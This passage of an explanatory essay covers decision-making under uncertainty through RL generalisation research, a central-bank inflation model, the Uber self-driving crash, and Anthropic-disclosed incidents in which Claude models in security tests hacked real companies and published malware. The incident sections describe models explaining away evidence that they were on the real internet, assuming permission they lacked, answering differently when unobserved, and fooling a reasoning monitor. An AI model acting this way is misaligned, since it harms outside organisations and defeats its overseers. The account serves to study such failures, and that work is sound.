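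If the loss is 200,000 instead of 200, the first step alone has an expected reward of about −2,000, and the agent would need more than 2,000 further steps to earn that back. If it has only 100 steps, it should never switch. The unequal-losses argument is therefore strongest when one mistake outweighs everything the agent could earn afterwards, or when the agent learns of the mistake too late to stop.

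### An action that is best in no single world

An agent that chose a more cautious estimate, acting as though the rare world were the real one, would correctly stay. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that sometimes no hypothesis in the posterior leads to the right action.

Their example has two equally likely worlds, A and B, and three actions. "Stay" earns 0 in both worlds. "Switch 1" earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, and "switch 2" loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B. An agent that is sure of A chooses switch 1, and an agent that is sure of B chooses switch 2. When the worlds are equally likely, each switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so an agent without memory should stay, even though staying is not the best action in either world. Staying is the best choice whenever the probability of A is between one third and two thirds.

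So an agent can't always find a good action by working out the best policy for each hypothesis and then choosing among those policies. A vote between switch 1 and switch 2 never produces "stay", however the votes are weighted. The agent has to consider every available action and estimate how well it would do in each world. The brake test on the icy floor was also not the best action under any single hypothesis, since it would have been a waste if the cart had known the floor's condition.

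### Repeating a wrong guess

In both of these examples, a single step can do serious harm. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a task in which each mistake is small and the harm comes from repetition. The agent has to name what an image shows. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent keeps guessing on the same image until it is right.

Suppose an image shows either a shirt or a coat, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with only one guess should say "shirt", which is why an ordinary image classifier can safely report its most probable label. If the agent can keep guessing but always acts on the same estimate, it is right on the first guess in 80% of cases and repeats the wrong answer forever in the other 20%.

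The best strategy is to guess the labels from most to least probable, eliminating each one that is wrong. Here the agent says "shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat", which takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 guesses on average.

An agent without memory can't eliminate anything, so it has to vary its guesses at random. If it says "shirt" with probability q each time, it needs 1/q guesses on average when the image shows a shirt and 1/(1 − q) when it shows a coat. The overall average is

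0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q).

The average number of guesses is lowest when 0.8/q² = 0.2/(1 − q)², so that q/(1 − q) = √0.8/√0.2 = 2. The agent should therefore say "shirt" two thirds of the time, which takes an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 guesses. In general, the best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities themselves is worse. Here that means q = 0.8, which takes an average of 1 + 1 = 2 guesses, the same as tossing a fair coin.

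Replacing the two hypotheses with an average doesn't help. In the averaged model, "shirt" succeeds with a probability of 0.8 at every attempt, as if the image might change between guesses. An agent that plans with this model expects to finish in 1/0.8 = 1.25 guesses by saying "shirt" every time. The 0.8 is correct for the first guess, but the model omits that the label stays the same, so the agent learns nothing from a failed guess.

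An agent that always acts on its most probable hypothesis, but applies Bayes' theorem after each wrong guess, will drop "shirt" after one failure and say "coat", which is the elimination strategy. So the guessing task is an argument against never updating the estimate, not against acting on one estimate at a time. The example with the loss of 200,000 is a stronger objection to acting on one estimate, because the agent can update only after it has suffered the loss.

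Ghosh and colleagues tested the guessing task on FashionMNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing with ten labels. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and ended each episode after at most 20 guesses. On new pictures, the agent either got the label right at once or repeated the same wrong answer. Poor exploration during training can't explain this, because the training data included every possible guess for every picture. The agent did worse on the new pictures than a version that guessed at random after one failure and a version that used elimination, although all three did equally well on the training pictures. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, remarks that even a completely random guesser eventually finds the right label.

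Many learning algorithms reward some randomness in the agent's actions, but randomness in the wrong places can be nearly useless. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, the agent descends through a series of left-or-right choices towards a goal that is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. If it ends up anywhere else, it starts again from the top. Without memory, its best policy is to toss a coin at the first choice and then keep going the same way, which succeeds on half of attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later choice, it succeeds on 19% of attempts when there are ten levels and 0.3% when there are fifty. The agent should be random only where it is uncertain, but a general bonus rewards randomness at every choice.

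### Four policies, and what followed

Nobody can list every possible world for a video game, let alone calculate the posterior, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, so that each represents a different guess about what the game is like in general. Training rewards each policy for playing well and penalizes it for deviating from a combined policy.

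LEEP forms the combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action, then rescaling these values so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose there were only two policies and two actions, left and right. If one policy chose left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, the highest values would be 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the agent would go left 53% of the time. If both policies gave left 0.9, the agent would go left 90% of the time, so it acts more randomly where its policies disagree.

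The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels, then played levels they had not seen. LEEP beat PPO, a standard algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO, unlike LEEP, got worse at new levels as it trained and ended up below the random policy it had started from. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO but fell short of LEEP, so part of the gain came from having several policies.

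These results date from 2021. LEEP used only four samples from the posterior, and the researchers called it a crude approximation. It also learns policies without memory, which can't rule out guesses that have already failed. At best, they can vary their guesses sensibly, as the 1.8-guess strategy does.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, kept the ensemble but changed what the agent does when its members disagree. They argued that random moves are a poor way to explore a maze, so their agent, ExpGen, switches to a separate policy trained to visit as many different states as possible. It returns to the ensemble when the members agree again. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. The exploring policy also carried over to new levels much better than a reward-seeking policy did.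 On Maze, it scored 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while the gap for the reward-seeking policy was 38.8%.

Zisselman and colleagues also showed that an agent with memory and several hypotheses can still fail. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes with the walls and goal hidden, expecting it to work out which training maze it was in by bumping into walls. It solved 85% of the training mazes, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. Ruling out training mazes can't identify a new maze, because the new maze was never among the hypotheses.

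More recent work applies the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn only from recorded data. In an example from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the agent gets 100 pulls and chooses between two levers each time. The records show that one lever pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. A sufficiently cautious agent always pulls the known lever. The Bayesian agent tries the unknown lever first, then keeps pulling whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the unknown lever is poor, and much better if it is good.

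An unlikely hypothesis can also be a reason for boldness. Suppose the unknown lever pays either 90% of the time or never, and ten pulls are enough to tell which. If it never pays, the agent forgoes about 5 payouts by trying it. If it pays 90% of the time, the agent gains about 40 over the full 100 pulls. The trial is worthwhile if the probability that the lever pays is above one in nine. An agent that acted only on its best estimate, that the lever never pays, would not try it and so would never learn whether the estimate was right.

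In tests on 33 datasets of recorded behaviour, the Bayesian method, NEUBAY, did about as well overall as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of situations. There is less to gain from considering alternative hypotheses when the recorded behaviour is already good.

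### American inflation in the 1970s

The most detailed study of an unlikely hypothesis in public policy is Cogley and Sargent's (2005) *The conquest of US inflation*, on why the Federal Reserve took so long to bring inflation down after the evidence had turned in favour of doing so. The working version, *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* (Cogley and Sargent, 2004), gives a fuller account of the calculations.

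In one example, a central bank considers three models of how inflation and unemployment are related. In the Samuelson–Solow model, the bank can keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. In the Solow–Tobin model, it can do so only temporarily. In the Lucas–Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so a predictable policy of high inflation does not reduce unemployment and the bank should always aim for zero inflation.

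Cogley and Sargent gave these models starting weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, because in 1960 economists had not yet invented the last two. They then gave the bank real American data, one quarter at a time. After each quarter, the bank re-estimated its models, updated their weights by Bayes' theorem, and chose the policy with the lowest average loss across all three.

The Samuelson–Solow model kept nearly all the weight through the 1960s, then lost almost all of it within about five years as inflation and unemployment rose together. The weight of the Lucas–Sargent model reached about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. If the bank had acted on its most probable model, it would have aimed for zero inflation from then on. But the policy it calculated at the end of 1975 was to lower inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years, and four years later it was to lower inflation from 9.75% to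 6.25%.

The reason was the two models that the bank now thought improbable. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of them predicted that unemployment would spiral upwards under a zero-inflation policy. In the mid-1970s, the explosive part of the forecast grew by a factor of up to about 1.2 every quarter. The bank's loss depends on the square of unemployment, so this part of the loss grew by a factor of up to about 1.44, while the bank discounted the future by only 1% a quarter. The total loss under that model was infinite, which made the weighted average across models infinite too, however small that model's weight, so the bank had to rule out zero inflation. Its recommended policy followed the Solow–Tobin model while that model predicted the spiral, and the Samuelson–Solow model once that one predicted it instead.

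When Cogley and Sargent raised the starting weight of the Solow–Tobin model from 0.01 to 0.6, the recommended inflation rate for the 1970s barely changed. The recommended rate fell later mainly because new data changed the estimates in the two improbable models, which then no longer predicted disaster.

This explanation warrants caution for several reasons. The imaginary bank often recommends higher and more erratic inflation for the 1970s than actually occurred, which Cogley and Sargent admit may deepen the puzzle. The bank also plans by anticipated utility, as if today's policy were permanent, whereas a real central bank would presumably give up on zero inflation well before unemployment became infinite. Cogley and Sargent tried giving the future less weight, but removing the infinite losses entirely would have required a discount rate of about 45% a quarter, which they considered implausible.

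The predicted disaster also depended on which variable the model's equation was set up to explain. At the end of 1975, the version of the Samuelson–Solow model that used unemployment to explain inflation implied that lowering inflation by one percentage point for two years would cost 58% of a year's output. When Cogley and Sargent instead used inflation to explain unemployment, the cost was close to zero, and equations of this kind fitted the data comparably well. The bank also considers three hypotheses about the form of the economy but uses only a point estimate of the coefficients within each, which it treats as exact. Whether a model predicts an explosion depends on that estimate.

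The historical claim is also disputable. Cogley and Sargent quote leading economists of the late 1970s who thought that reducing inflation would be ruinously expensive. Arthur Okun estimated that each percentage-point reduction would cost about $200 billion of production, roughly a tenth of GDP. If policymakers shared this mainstream view, they may have kept inflation high simply because they thought the pessimistic models were probably right.

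Christina and David Romer offer a different explanation, which Sargent summarises in a comment on their work. They argue that by 1970 the Fed had accepted that inflation couldn't permanently lower unemployment, but that it misjudged how low unemployment could go before inflation rose. If so, the Fed's mistake was a bad point estimate, not caution about an improbable model. In *Learning and the Great Inflation*, however, Carboni and Ellison estimated a model of a Fed that learns as it goes, and found that the data favoured a version in which policy responds to uncertainty. That supports the general idea that uncertainty affected the Fed's decisions, but not the specific claim that an improbable model determined them.

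### Invented catastrophes

If a hypothesis with almost no weight can decide what a central bank does, then anyone who wants to block an action seems to need only a story in which it ends in disaster. Cogley and Sargent acknowledge that a bank which keeps adding exotic models may find that every policy leads to an infinite loss in at least one of them, and they mention a proposal to exclude models whose probability falls below a threshold.

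An invented disaster may be too improbable to matter. Suppose switching earns 1 per step, and someone claims that it might lose a million. If the probability of that is one in ten million, the possible loss lowers the expected reward by 0.1, and the agent should still switch. But that person can raise the claimed loss to a billion. The agent should probably find this harder to believe, but Bayes' theorem doesn't require the probability to fall a thousandfold to match. If the probability stays the same, the possible loss lowers the expected reward by 100, and the agent should stay.

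But one can just as easily invent a disaster that follows from staying. If the two disasters are equally likely and equally bad, they lower the value of both actions by the same amount and don't change the choice. A feared disaster should affect the decision only if there is more reason to expect it from one action than from another. The central bank had such a reason, though a shaky one. Two of the three models, both well known and fitted to American data, predicted a depression if the bank went straight to zero inflation, and none of the three predicted one under its more gradual policy.

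Infinite losses are a separate problem. If a model predicts an infinite loss, evidence against it has no effect unless it reduces the model's weight to exactly zero. If the loss is finite, evidence that lowers the weight can change the decision. For example, if the bank had judged a depression to be 50 times as bad as low inflation was good, the pessimistic models would have needed a combined weight of about 2% to block zero inflation. People can then debate whether 50 is the right number and whether the weight was above 2%.

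An agent that takes a possible disaster seriously can often still act, by choosing a version of the action that keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the danger. By the bank's calculations, the best policy was still to lower inflation, but more slowly. A hypothesis too weak to justify abandoning a plan may still justify a precaution that sacrifices little.

Real but rare dangers are the hardest cases because small probabilities are difficult to estimate. If switching loses 200 in the rare world and earns 1 otherwise, the agent should switch only if the probability of the rare world is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Suppose the agent has records from 100 similar sites, and none was the rare world. The chance of this record is 90% if the true rate is 0.1%, and 37% if it is 1%. The record is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate, although the agent should switch at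 0.1% and stay at 1%. An agent that began with a strong belief in the higher rate should still stay.

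## Two incidents in which evidence was lost to a single interpretation

An agent can learn that a rare danger is more likely than it assumed only if it keeps the evidence and uses it to revise its estimate. In two well-documented incidents, software repeatedly received evidence of a danger and still acted as if there were no danger. A self-driving test car discarded its record of a pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her. An AI model in a security test kept finding signs that it was on the real internet, and nearly every time it interpreted them as part of a simulation.

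### One label at a time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own driving software and was testing it on public roads, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is the fullest account of the crash.

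The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software gave each object a single label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if it couldn't classify the object. The label determined the object's likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be travelling along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's past positions to generate several possible paths. It then adjusted the car's speed or course if the object seemed likely to get in the way.

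The software considered more than one possible future, but all of them assumed that the current label was right. Once it had labeled an object a vehicle, it could compare different ways the vehicle might move, but it could not allow for a 30% chance that the object was a person on foot.

When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. In Tempe, the sensors were following the same woman the whole time as she crossed the road, so her earlier positions were still relevant after her label changed. The rule can make sense when a tracker switches between objects, such as from a parked car to a cyclist riding past it, because the car's old positions don't help predict where the cyclist is going.

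The software also had no general rule for predicting that people would cross roads away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", predicted that they would stay where they were, and disregarded them unless they were already in the car's path.

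### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected the woman, who was walking towards that lane from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the lane to the left and stationary |
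| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For most of this time, the software treated the woman as stationary whenever it gave her a new label. If the label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. At 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to pass her, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

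Her past positions would have been a much better guide than her labels. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her. When the car came out of a curve 1.7 seconds later, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, going by the road's measurements. She was therefore walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the car reached her, which closely matches the record. Extending a straight line through these two early positions would have revealed the danger 3.9 seconds before impact, without any label.

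These positions are approximate, and a tracker's measurements are noisier than a reconstruction. But the software had discarded most of the tracking history it could have used. At 3.9 seconds, its history for the current label went back only 0.3 seconds, during which the woman had walked less than two feet.

The lost seconds mattered because the software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 140 feet to stop. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. It came within 140 feet about two seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

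By the time the software detected the emergency, it could not have stopped the car within its limits. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because the system produced false alarms and the operator might take over. After that second, its design still did not let it brake hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

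### Why the crash had more than one cause

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's past positions when the label changes. The company also simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, the software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that time.

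The simulation doesn't show how much of this improvement came from keeping the positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that the newer version contained other changes. For example, the software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It also labelled the woman correctly early on, so her label may not have changed again, and keeping past positions matters only when a label changes. A test that isolated the fix would have rerun the old software with only the rule about past positions changed.

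The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about 6 seconds before impact, and looked up with about 1 second left. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to react. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk as further factors.

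The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The loss of her past positions helps explain why Uber's software did not predict the crossing, but it was one of several failures that led to her death.

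### Keeping every label would not have been enough

Even if Uber's software had kept all the labels it used, with a probability for each, it would not have predicted that the woman would walk in front of the car. Under "vehicle" and "bicycle", it would have predicted travel along the next lane, and under "other", no movement. An average over all three would therefore still have wrongly predicted a clear path. The correct hypothesis was missing from the set, as it was for the agents that searched for an unfamiliar maze among the mazes they had trained on.

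The software needed a hypothesis such as "a pedestrian is crossing here", or the simpler "this object will keep moving as it has so far". Both were plausible. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators to handle such encounters.

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these crashes to unnecessary braking, but a car that brakes sharply for every object near its lane is dangerous to the traffic behind it.

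The car could have responded to a possible crossing by braking gently. If it had started slowing at 2 metres per second squared 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later than it did, at about 23 mph. In that extra second the woman would have walked roughly 6 feet further and might have cleared its path. If she had turned out to be a cyclist staying in the next lane, the car would have lost a few seconds. Because a collision is so much worse than a short delay, even a modest probability of a crossing justified slowing down. Driving systems that carry several hypotheses about a scene can make this choice.

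### Three Claude models that left their simulation

The Uber software logged labels and positions. The language models in the other incident also wrote out their reasoning, so we can read how they responded when the evidence went against their first interpretation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that versions of the company's AI model, Claude, had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet available. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is normal in tests of what a model can do.

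Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In all four runs where this happened, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software in a public repository, where it expected the fictional target to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed the objection, concluding that the environment was staged because the systems gave the date as 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine. It published the software, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's data. When automated scanners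 installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise, and it never revisited its conclusion.

An unnamed research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system, which it also mistook for part of the exercise. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the challenge, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It wrote that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. They had been told this in the prompt, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that an exercise has reached real systems. Anthropic noted that only the newest model had stopped on its own, but warned that three isolated incidents were not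 a controlled comparison.

Anthropic has since moved away from this view. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a longer September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

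Most of the public evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic. The company has released the Mythos 5 transcript and engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, apart from limited redactions. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

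### Signs that never added up

A model that starts out nearly certain of a simulation is right to doubt the first sign that it is wrong. Suppose the prompt leaves it 99% sure, and each new sign is five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities:

| Signs so far | Probability of the real internet |
|---|---|
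| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

After one sign against it, a simulation is still by far the better explanation. But a model is wrong to treat the sign as irrelevant for that reason and return to its original 99% confidence before judging the next one. If it does this each time, it can dismiss any number of signs, each for a reason that sounds sensible.

The signs in a real case are not fully independent, because a simulation detailed enough to fake one part of the internet would probably fake others too. Later signs should therefore count for less than the first. But the model's estimate should also depend on how likely it was that anyone had built such a detailed simulation for one exercise.

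Anthropic tried to measure how far Mythos 5 had misread its evidence. It took the outputs the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably indicated real systems. In the original run, the model clearly described only three of them, or 1%, as real. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address whether the remaining 27% were real.

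The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included the prompt's claim that there was no internet. A careful reasoner who had read that claim would also have leaned towards thinking it was a simulation. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself.

A different test avoids some of these problems because it compares the model with itself at different points in the run. Anthropic paused the recorded run many times and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by about the 250th of its 1,881 actions, and was close to zero when the model published the software after about 1,400 actions.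 Its answers moved in the wrong direction, since it had meanwhile received more evidence that it was using the real internet.

The two systems lost evidence in nearly opposite ways. The Uber software changed its label for the woman too readily, and each change erased her earlier positions. Mythos 5 still had access to much of its earlier evidence, but it rarely changed its interpretation and read each new piece of evidence in light of it. A better memory would have helped the car, but it would have done little for Mythos 5 unless the model had also let the evidence count against its plan.

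### Whether the belief was what mattered

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing the record at two points before the model had committed to the attack, then letting the model continue many times from each point. Some edits made the environment look more real, and others more simulated.

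At the later of the two points, evidence of the real internet raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that the repository looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet ended the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

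Anthropic's questions about harm had a similar result. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. The questioner asked why it was proceeding when it had said it would not take this step against a real target. Mythos 5 called its 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. It also argued that the immediate step, registering an account, did no harm in itself. Across all cases where it had admitted that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

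A 5% chance of attacking a real organisation should have been enough for Mythos 5 to change its action, since it stood to gain only a solved exercise. Instead, it changed its estimate of the probability. Its choice of action seems to have influenced the estimate, which makes this a different failure from acting on a point estimate based only on the evidence.

Mythos 5 did sometimes consider both hypotheses. Anthropic found five places where it reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but it did not check whether the step was acceptable in either case. None of the five involved a harmful step, so they are only weak evidence of how it handled the question in general.

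It remains unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. But the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was told that operators would not read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that try to translate the model's internal activity into words sometimes produced "this is real" while the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

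### The model that checked and stopped

The research model fared best in the July disclosure. Unlike Mythos 5, it ran experiments after losing its target to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and it deliberated at length over the results. This probing produced useful evidence, including genuine security certificates.

The model still wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It classified 31% of the evidence from this period as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. A separate copy, shown the same items one at a time, classified 66% as real. Some of the evidence was mixed, since certain replies had come back implausibly fast. But the error was not a fluke, because the model concluded in favour of a simulation 75% of the time when Anthropic replayed the deliberation.

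The model's decision to stop may have been unusual. Anthropic restarted it many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, and it backed down within ten further actions in only 5.5% of runs. The model never backed down when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the evidence did have some effect. If each further action had carried an independent chance of stopping, the model might well have stopped eventually, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent.

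This shows why Anthropic warned against comparing the models. On the July evidence, the research model noticed its mistake and Mythos 5 did not, but with repeated runs, the research model's good outcome appears to have been unusual. The models still differ, however. When questioned about its reasoning, the research model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its view and concluded that the environment was real.

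### What keeping both hypotheses would have required

Deciding in advance which observations would count as evidence of the real internet would have helped both Mythos 5 and the research model. The research model ran reasonable tests, but it could still explain away each result after seeing it. If it had written down beforehand that a genuine certificate would make a simulation much less likely, the certificate would have been harder to dismiss.

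The models also needed an action that was acceptable both in a simulation and on the real internet, such as staying on the machines named in the task or stopping to report that something was wrong. This would have prevented a break-in on the real internet and only left an exercise unsolved in a simulation. However, the original tests made stopping difficult. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns in every run restarted from the point where it lost its target. When runs were restarted from a later point, after the model had deliberated about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

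None of this would have helped Opus 4.7 much. It had correctly recognised that its target was a real company, so considering that the target might be simulated would have added nothing. Its mistake was to assume that it had permission. The company was reachable and had the right name, and the model almost never questioned whether that made it a legitimate target. This assumption could also be called a hypothesis, but it concerned what the model was allowed to do, and evidence about whether the system was real could not settle that. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. It should have asked for permission or treated the lack of clear permission as a reason to stop.

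Oversight of such models can also fail by relying on a single interpretation. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The software would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistake, but one that blocks connections to outside systems does not depend on that account.

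In follow-up tests, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The result therefore doesn't show whether they had recognised the simulation or would have said the same on the real internet.

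The simplest remedy is to change the prompt, and Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording was a claim about the context, and when it turned out to be false, it gave the models a reason to regard the real internet as fake. The new instruction applies whether the internet is real or simulated, so a model can comply without working out which it is.

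Instructions can also become less effective as a run continues. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, and the model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before a harmful step, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a single sentence at the start may not be enough.

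## Adapting one model while acting

Both systems in those incidents kept receiving evidence that could have corrected them, so the fault may lie in their design rather than in the use of point estimates. An agent that starts with a wrong estimate can often correct it soon by updating properly after every observation. But an agent's observations depend on its actions, and one that acts on a wrong estimate may never take the action that would reveal the error.

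### The adaptive loop

Engineers call the method certainty-equivalent adaptive control. Bošković and Han divide it into three steps in *Certainty Equivalence Adaptive Control of Plants with Unmatched Uncertainty using State Feedback*. The designer works out the control law that would be ideal if the system's parameters were known, adds an estimator that updates estimates of those parameters as the system responds, and then substitutes the latest estimates for the true values in the control law. The controller keeps updating its estimates and control law as it acts, for as long as the system runs.

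One of their motivations is an aircraft that suffers damage in flight. The aircraft no longer handles as it did, and the pilot may have to steer with the engines, which respond slowly. A controller that estimates the new parameters can compensate for the damage and show the pilot what has changed.

For linear systems with one unknown parameter, Bošković and Han prove that every signal stays bounded and the output converges to the desired path. The designer must know the parameter's range and the form of the rest of the system, and the analysis includes no outside disturbances. For some nonlinear systems, plugging in a single estimate is not enough, and Bošković and Han's design keeps three estimates of the same parameter.

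The proof doesn't show that the estimate converges to the true value. A controller can follow its path with a wrong parameter as long as the error doesn't affect the movements it is making. This is harmless if the controller only has to follow the path, but an agent that also has to find out which action is best may never do so.

Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a day at a price of p. Its best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day. The shop doesn't know this formula and estimates its sales from experience as 4 − p/4. Under that estimate the best price is 8, at which it expects to sell 2 units. It does sell 2, because 10 − 8 = 2. Every day at that price adds data that agree with the estimate, so the shop keeps charging 8 and earns 16 a day instead of 25.

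One day at a price of 7 would reveal the error, because the shop would sell 3 units instead of the 2.25 it expected. But by its own estimate it would earn only 15.75 that day, so it has no reason to try that price. One price gives only one point on a line, and the shop needs two points to know the slope. Control engineers say such data lack persistent excitation, meaning the inputs vary too little to determine all the parameters.

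### Long quiet, then a burst

The shop's error costs it money at a steady rate. In a system with feedback, the same lack of information can cause sudden failures, which engineers call bursting.

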